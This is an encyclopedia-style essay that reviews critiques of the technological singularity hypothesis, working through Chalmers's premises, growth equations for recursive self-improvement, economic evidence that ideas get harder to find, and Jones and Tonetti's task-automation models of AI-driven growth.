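# Critiques of the technological singularity hypothesis: arguments from economics, neuroscience, complexity science and AI research

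## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines able to improve themselves set off a runaway rise in intelligence, technology or economic output. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that this turning point will come. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with him about technology "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, revived the term in a magazine article in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it with a book in 2005.

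Academics mostly ignored the idea for decades. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted this, and in *The Singularity* he set out the argument in steps that opponents could challenge one by one. Many did, and Chalmers answered a symposium of 26 contributions in a reply also titled *The Singularity*. In 2012 Amnon Eden and three co-editors published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays and commentaries in which philosophers, biologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers debated the idea. People mean at least four different things by the singularity, and an objection that defeats one of them may not apply to the others.

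### Four versions of the claim

The statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest developed version of the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

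The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can occur without leading to an intelligence explosion.

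Much of Good's paper has aged well. He expected the machine to run on vast artificial neural networks and to learn by reinforcement, much as a child does. The paper's weak spot is a claim about price that he didn't support. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then "fairly probably" twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Many later critics ask why going from human level to far beyond it should take so little extra effort.

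Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's mechanism but drew a different conclusion from it, about the limits of foresight. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from a single computer, large networks, close links between people and machines, or improvements to human biology. He based his timing on steadily improving hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This version of the hypothesis requires only one mind sufficiently beyond ours, not any particular growth curve.

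Unusually for a proponent, Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up", and people would remember the period as a golden age and an end of progress.

Kurzweil's version of the hypothesis relies on accelerating progress and requires no threshold. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argued that each stage supplies the methods that build the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology gets cheaper, more money flows into it, and the exponent rises too. When one method reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it.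 *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice that pace, it yields 20 years' worth of progress, the second yields 40, the tenth yields 10,240, and the total is 20,460. This total depends on the assumed doubling, and critics dispute the historical data behind it.

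Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He said explicitly that growth rates stay finite throughout. Unlike Vinge, who described the singularity as an opaque wall, he held that people can reason usefully about what lies beyond it.

Economists define the singularity in terms of output and growth. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described a boundary in computing and AI beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply. He stressed that cheap computing does not guarantee this, since production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods such as food that information cannot provide. Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information can replace everything else. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, used "singularities" for a stronger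 outcome, in which machine intelligence or economic growth becomes unbounded in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite on a particular date.

One version of the hypothesis could be true without the others. A machine might outthink every scientist alive while the economy grew at only four per cent because copper and building permits were scarce. Growth might also soar because of very many machines no cleverer than a good engineer. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word and far from Good's.

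### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers took Good's version as the core meaning. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
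2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban, or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a critic who expects AI++ in 2150 does not contradict Chalmers.

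Neuroscience bears mainly on the equivalence premise. Chalmers supported this premise partly through whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argued that if the brain is a machine and we can simulate machines, we can eventually build AI. Critics reply that brains are far harder to copy than this suggests, or that no computer could do what they do. But the premise holds if any one route to AI works. Chalmers also argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to as well, and he listed machine learning among the possible methods. Objections to copying brains do not rule out that method.

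The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Learning algorithms look much more promising. Some AI researchers and complexity scientists reject a more basic assumption, that intelligence is a single scale a machine could move up. Chalmers avoided this assumption by considering any capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming, and asking whether the abilities we care about rise with it. This keeps the argument valid but raises a new empirical question, because a machine might get much better at writing programs without getting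 much better at curing disease.

The hypothesis depends mostly on the amplification premise, which both economists and AI researchers attack. Chalmers named the premise's crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, capability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in Chalmers's own example, even an infinite series of machines never gets more than about 21 per cent beyond its starting point.

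Chalmers conceded that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can make large differences in what gets designed, citing Turing, who gave us the computer when the average person produced nothing comparable. This is weak support because it concerns the size of one step, while the thesis requires that later steps not shrink. His better argument was that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a huge rise in speed would have many of the same effects. He thought the most likely obstacle overall was motivational, with people or machines choosing not to continue.

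There is also an argument for an explosion in speed. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips, and doubling chip speed takes two years of their working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings inside four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would stop the series before that point, but he saw little reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

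Economists who argue that unautomated work will hold back growth dispute a further step, from AI++ to soaring economic output, which the economic version of the hypothesis needs but Chalmers's argument does not. Similarly, complexity scientists who doubt that anyone can forecast technology challenge Vinge's and Kurzweil's predicted dates more than Chalmers's premises.

### The growth equation

Much recent work replaces Chalmers's string of generations with a single equation. Ord gives the standard form, in which A is some measure of AI capability:

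dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate of change of A, the capability added per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability affects the speed of further progress. It is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. One per cent more capability makes progress about half a per cent faster if r is 0.5, and about two per cent faster if r is 2.

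A worked example shows how much this number matters. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year in every case.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 1.56 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 1.65 |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | 1.67 |
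| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 2.00 |

If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still rises without limit, so the diminishing returns are milder than in Chalmers's shrinking series. If r is exactly one, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If r is above one, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and A goes to infinity at a finite date, the vertical asymptote. That date is year 10 for r = 2 and year 100 for r = 1.1.

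As the last column shows, a short run of data is unlikely to settle the matter. After five years, the process that is slowing down and the one heading for infinity at year 100 differ by about 7 per cent, which is well within the error of most attempts to measure what an AI system can do.

The approach can be useful even though nothing real becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. Modellers expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail as growth nears some limit, much as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic but not its end. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the growth before it could still bring enormous change. Ord also argues that a true asymptote requires stricter conditions than this equation suggests.

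### What a critic may deny

A critic can deny that a singularity is possible, that it is near, or that it would be sudden, and people confuse these positions. John Searle and Roger Penrose, whom Vinge cites as the respected sceptics of his day, doubted that a computer could have a mind. Chalmers defended the hypothesis but doubted that a singularity was close. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it better than even odds by 2100. Nordhaus likewise set out how an economic singularity could happen and concluded from his tests that it was not near.

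Suddenness is another separate claim. Someone could accept an r of 1.1, which implies an eventual asymptote, and still expect several decades of what looks like ordinary exponential growth. The philosopher Dan Williams takes a broadly similar view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), arguing that the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale of the change AI enthusiasts expect, but not against its direction. He also thinks that sceptics have to accept that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

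Doubt about a singularity is no reason to be calm about AI, because Good's proviso that the machine be docile applies equally to one that arrives after forty years of steady improvement.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Many of the classic objections date from a time when AI could do very little. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. That description is now out of date. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI systems had solved another of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems earlier that year, and had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software.

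Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. He also cites the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

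The objection that machines will never do serious intellectual work is therefore much weaker than it was in 1993 or 2010. This does not settle the proportionality thesis. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. This is already recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. But we cannot infer the value of r from it, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can speed up for a time even if r is well below one.

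## Whether new ideas get harder to find

Economists' most basic objection to the singularity hypothesis is that each discovery makes the next one harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In *Growth and Ideas*, Charles Jones (2004) compares research to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one take longer. Economists have long separated this effect from the effect of adding researchers, which can speed up research even as ideas get harder to find. If AI research is like this, cleverer machines will face harder problems, and their extra cleverness may not be enough to keep progress from slowing.

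### An equation for producing ideas

The usual way to model this goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Write A for the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and L for the number of researchers. Then:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^φ

The left side is the rate at which researchers add new ideas, and k is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers increases the number of ideas produced at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, as when several firms race for the same patent, so λ is probably below 1. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41 per cent more ideas.

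The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present research. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, which raises φ; economists call this "standing on shoulders". Using up the easy ideas, or "fishing out", lowers φ. Past discoveries help research on balance if φ is positive and hinder it if φ is negative.

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation that Ord uses, with φ in place of r. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

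growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so growth slows unless the number of researchers rises too. This holds even when φ is positive, so the percentage growth rate can fall while each researcher has more ideas per year than any predecessor did.

Paul Romer's influential 1990 model in effect set φ to exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers could then sustain constant growth indefinitely, and a growing number would make growth accelerate. Jones rejected this because the number of researchers in the industrialized economies had risen enormously without a rise in growth. In Jones's version, φ is below 1, and steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers. If that number grows at a rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/(1−φ). Since the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely,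 Jones concluded that population growth ultimately determines the rate of technological growth.

Keeping technology growing at a constant rate can require a much larger research staff. Suppose technology is growing at 2 per cent a year, with λ = 1 and φ = −1. By the time technology has doubled, the bottom of the fraction has risen fourfold. If the research staff has doubled over the same period, growth falls to 2 × 2 ÷ 4, or 1 per cent. Keeping it at 2 per cent would have taken four times the original staff. If duplicated research lowers λ to 0.75, the doubled staff has the effect of only 1.68 times as many people, growth falls to 0.84 per cent, and keeping it at 2 per cent would take more than six times the original staff.

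### What the data show

Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in real industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that rising salaries would not look like rising effort.

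Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort as at the start, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Research productivity in raising yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell by about 5 per cent a year. They also compared research on cancer and heart disease with the years of life it saved, and found that productivity fell at a similar rate.

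For the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth has dropped by nearly half. On these figures, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results alongside evidence from other papers and reaches much the same conclusion.

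There is little doubt that percentage growth per researcher has fallen, but what the decline means is less clear. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why constant percentage growth per researcher should be the benchmark. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three million times, while research effort rose only 18-fold. A researcher in 2014 therefore added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. Ideas got harder to find only in the sense that each researcher contributed a smaller percentage improvement.

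Growth stays constant only if L^λ rises in proportion to A^(1−φ). Effort rose 18-fold while density rose three-million-fold. If there is no duplication (λ = 1), this makes 1−φ about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. The same method gives a φ of about −2.1 for the economy as a whole. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but very gradually in the first and steeply in the second. A critic who wants to apply this evidence to AI has to say which case AI research resembles.

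### Thorstad's case

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas among several arguments against the hypothesis. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that their intelligence would then accelerate for long enough to leave them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

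Thorstad first argues that sustained acceleration of this kind is unusual, so the claim starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. Many things grow fast for a while and then level off. In a well-known 1960 model, world population reached infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Even if AI is accelerating today, a defender of the claim needs a reason to think the acceleration will continue across many orders of magnitude.

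Thorstad's demand seems right for the full hypothesis, but weaker claims need less support. Someone might expect AI to accelerate for five years, become a hundred times more capable on some reasonable measure, and then level off. That gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human, but it would still be one of the largest events in economic history. Thorstad's argument gives much less reason to doubt this prediction.

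Thorstad adds older evidence to Bloom and colleagues' case that new ideas are getting harder to find. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. He concedes that AI would escape one cause of the decline, which is that people struggle to master an ever larger body of knowledge. But he holds that fishing out, in which the easiest ideas are found first and harder ones remain, is "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect AI too.

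He also argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the gains compound too. In chips, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, while the gains compounded to a factor of three million.

Bottlenecks can also limit improvement. Thorstad uses an example from Aghion, Jones and Jones. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating power, and these will not all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In software, researchers have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, and these may be close to their best possible performance.

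The point about hardware is stronger than the one about software, because software does not look close to its limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Thorstad also says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His illustration supports only the weaker claim. A process could become ten times faster, which would be a very large change, before a bottleneck stopped it from speeding up further.

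Physical limits are the least controversial part of the case. Transistors are now about ten atoms across, packing more of them together creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles and slow down. Most defenders accept this and dispute only how far away the limits are. Moore's law is a poor example for the critics on this point, because it held for decades before transistors approached the size of an atom.

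### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then asks whether the best arguments for the hypothesis overcome these obstacles, and finds that Chalmers barely tries to address them. Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis is the example of Turing. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design a computer. Both objections seem decisive against the example, though the thesis might still be true for other reasons.

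The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it ("optimization power") divided by the effort each unit of improvement requires ("recalcitrance"). Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gave for expecting recalcitrance to be low. Three describe plausible improvements: simplifying the first emulated brain, training a system on far more text, and running it on better hardware. But Bostrom does not show that such gains would continue for long. The other two are that a single software insight might suffice, and that machines might start to improve themselves once their general reasoning is good enough. Thorstad says these do little more than restate the hypothesis.

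Bostrom's explosion also requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. His evidence was that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months or so under roughly constant effort. If that were so, recalcitrance would have fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. If a system's design effort is also proportional to its intelligence, r is 2 and intelligence reaches infinity in 18 months.

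Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since chip research needed 18 times as much of it, and that recalcitrance was therefore rising. He is right that effort rose, but it does not follow that recalcitrance rose for hardware. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, not per doubling, and by that definition the chip figures show it falling about 160,000-fold. Using the actual effort in Bostrom's model lowers r from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

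Thorstad's objection succeeds only with a separate premise, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Similarly, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in the playing strength of chess programs. Bostrom therefore cannot infer the growth of intelligence directly from the growth of hardware. This is a serious problem for his argument, but it is separate from the question of whether ideas get harder to find.

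### Copying the researchers

An obvious reply to the fishing-out argument is to add more researchers. It takes decades to raise and train a human scientist. Once a laboratory has an AI system that can do the same work, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and research effort might then grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's remark that fishing out is a feature of problems does not answer this reply, because the remark is about φ and the reply is about L.

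From the formula for the growth rate, growth speeds up when

λ × (growth rate of L) > (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A)

Whether copying can achieve this depends on where the copies come from.

Suppose a laboratory raises its research effort a thousandfold at once and then stops adding copies. Growth jumps, then declines as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old rate once A has multiplied by 1,000^(λ/(1−φ)). That factor is about nine using the figures for the whole economy and more than 10^15 using those for chips, though in the second case growth would surely reach physical limits first. Neither case is strictly an intelligence explosion, because growth slows continuously after the initial jump, but the distinction might not matter to people living through the second.

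If the laboratory buys more chips every year, so that the number of copies grows at a steady rate n, growth settles at λn/(1−φ), just as it does with human researchers. Growth might be very fast, since n could be far higher for chips than for people, but it is ordinary exponential growth and lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for the chips.

For runaway growth, the improvements themselves have to supply the extra researchers. This could happen if A measures the efficiency of AI software, because doubling the efficiency might let the same chips run twice as many copies. Let s be the elasticity of research effort with respect to A, so that a 1 per cent improvement in A raises L by s per cent with no new chips. L is then proportional to A^s, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

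dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λs)

This is the growth equation once more, with r = φ + λs. Copying produces self-sustaining acceleration when φ + λs is greater than 1, or equivalently when

s > (1 − φ)/λ

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly affect the discovery of new ones, with strength φ. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds new algorithms. The strength of this loop corresponds to λs. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum of the two strengths exceeds 1.

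The size of s that the reply needs varies a great deal:

| Case | λ | φ | s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, no duplication | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same φ, heavy duplication | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Past ideas neither help nor hinder, heavy duplication | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole US economy, no duplication | 1 | −2.1 | 3.1 |

If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of copies, s is 1. That is more than enough in the first two cases and far too little in the others. The copying reply could therefore still be right despite the economists' evidence, but that depends on the exponents in AI research itself, not just on how easily software can be copied. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the combined loops in AI research are still too weak but getting stronger.

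Several things could move s or λ away from these simple values. Better algorithms may make each copy more capable as well as cheaper to run, which would raise s above 1. But AI researchers also need chips for experiments, so a laboratory that runs ten times as many copies with no more chips for experiments will probably get much less than ten times the research. Copies of a single model might also try the same ideas, including the same dead ends, which would lower λ, although a laboratory can coordinate its own copies more closely than rival firms coordinate their staff.

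Cunningham and colleagues add that any of these elasticities could change over time. Copying might push r above 1 for several doublings, until a shortage of chips for experiments brings it back below 1. Progress would then speed up, possibly dramatically, before slowing.

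## Whether unautomated tasks hold back economic growth

Even if AI software improves at a runaway pace, the economy might not grow that fast, because it also depends on people to lay cables, run drug trials and persuade customers. Economists call an essential task that limits total output a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger. A seal failure destroyed the shuttle, and improving its other parts would not have prevented that.

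Computers are the standard example of unautomated tasks limiting growth. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer in the 1970s, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones thinks AI may well change it, but slowly, because most of the tasks that limit output have to be automated first.

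### The task model

Aghion and colleagues built this idea into a growth model in which production consists of many tasks and machines gradually take over more of them. Bottlenecks can restrain growth in their model, but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let machines and people improve at different rates and fit the model to American data. In simplified form, their production function is:

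Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that the economy completes. The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Either machines or people can do a given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

With only two tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If the economy completes one unit of each task, output is 0.5. Raising the first task to 10 units lifts output to 0.91, and raising it to infinity lifts output only to 1, double the starting level. If σ is 2 instead, output starts at 4, reaches 121 when the first task rises to 100 units, and has no ceiling. Whether a technology that improves only some tasks can raise total output without limit therefore depends on whether σ is below 1.

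Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Most of these studies find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which should overstate σ because they include the effect of firms handing new tasks to machines. Spending on computers is also consistent with a low σ. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected if σ is below 1.

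The same mechanism produces Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When some activities improve quickly and others barely at all, the fast ones become cheaper and shrink as a share of spending, while the slow ones take up a growing share. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Overall growth comes to depend on the activities that improve least. If 5 per cent of tasks always require people, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, their figure for how fast people get better at those tasks. That economy would be much richer than today's but would grow more slowly.

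The cost disease can benefit the people who do the unautomated work. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are better paid. Jones says this is because they do more than read scans.

### What infinite software would be worth

Suppose AI made one group of tasks infinitely productive overnight, and that those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy. Jones and Tonetti show that output would be multiplied by:

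(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output is multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. With σ at 0.3, the gain is below 1 per cent. They also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive raises output by less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's essay gives a gain of 19 per cent even when cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

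These numbers are so small partly because the formula holds everything else fixed. The programmers and accountants whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards. At the other extreme, suppose all the freed labour and equipment were just as useful in the remaining tasks. The exponent then becomes 1/(1−σ), and the gains are much larger:

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
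|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.03 | × 1.02 | × 1.04 |
| 33% | × 1.19 | × 1.78 | × 1.50 | × 2.25 |
| 95% | × 3.6 | × 72 | × 20 | × 400 |

An accountant would not be fully productive as an electrician, so the true gain should lie between the two estimates. For software, the gain is small even under the most generous assumption, at 4 per cent, but for cognitive work it depends heavily on the assumption, ranging from 19 to 78 per cent. The formula also omits the new ideas that unlimited cognitive work might produce, which could make the remaining tasks easier. The gain is still finite in every case.

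### How much past growth came from automation

To see how fast weak links disappear in practice, Jones and Tonetti looked at where past growth came from. They studied total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. In American private business it grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023. Their model splits this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

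The baseline is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from everything else unrelated to machines. Jones and Tonetti estimate it at −0.1 per cent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and capital's share of income averaged 0.35, so essentially all the growth came from machines.

In this model, automating a task doesn't immediately raise productivity, because a firm switches to a machine when its cost falls to that of a worker doing the same task. Productivity rises afterwards as the machine keeps improving, while the worker improves little.

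Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had stopped giving them new tasks in 1950. They calculate that the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that they made up very little of the economy, and growth would have depended on the slowly improving human tasks. On this account, better machines raise growth mainly when they spread to more of the economy, so enormous progress in one sector would not be enough to drive rapid growth overall.

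The calculation requires an estimate of the share of tasks machines performed in each decade, but no statistical agency collects this data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals. Based on the average of these estimates, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

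Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", which is fair. It uses a language model's judgements about thousands of historical details in place of data, and they have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to estimate a margin of error. In the January version of the paper, they called it the key "weak link" in their results.

The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 per cent. Automation might still have mattered a great deal, but the method would no longer show it. The lost growth also depends on σ, and is 57 per cent if σ is 0.1 and 134 per cent if σ is 0.5. The figure of 87 per cent is best read as meaning that most of the growth would be lost, if ChatGPT's estimate is roughly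 right.

### Two simulations of the future

The simulations add research to the model. They represent the production of new ideas with an equation like the one in the previous section, with λ set to 1 and φ to −2, so ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti describe a flywheel in which automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks.

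In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, in which machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be without the acceleration.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation is an extreme case, not a forecast. Its growth rate is already 4.2 per cent in 2020, about twice the real rate.

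Jones and Tonetti write the total strength of the feedback in their model as Φ, which plays the same role as r in the growth equation. In the fast simulation Φ is 2.06, well above the threshold of 1. With those numbers the simple equation would reach infinity in 23 years, but the full simulation takes about 40, a delay they attribute to weak links. In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold, and growth would settle at 19 per cent a year after a very long time. A small error in the inputs, which include ChatGPT's estimates, could push Φ past 1. Even the slow simulation is therefore poor evidence that an economic singularity can never happen, though it is better evidence that one would start slowly.

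People often debate whether some jobs will always need a human. In the slow simulation, the answer makes no visible difference for 75 years, because a task that will eventually be automated holds growth back just as much until then as one that never will be. In the fast simulation, income may or may not become infinite around 2060, depending on the answer.

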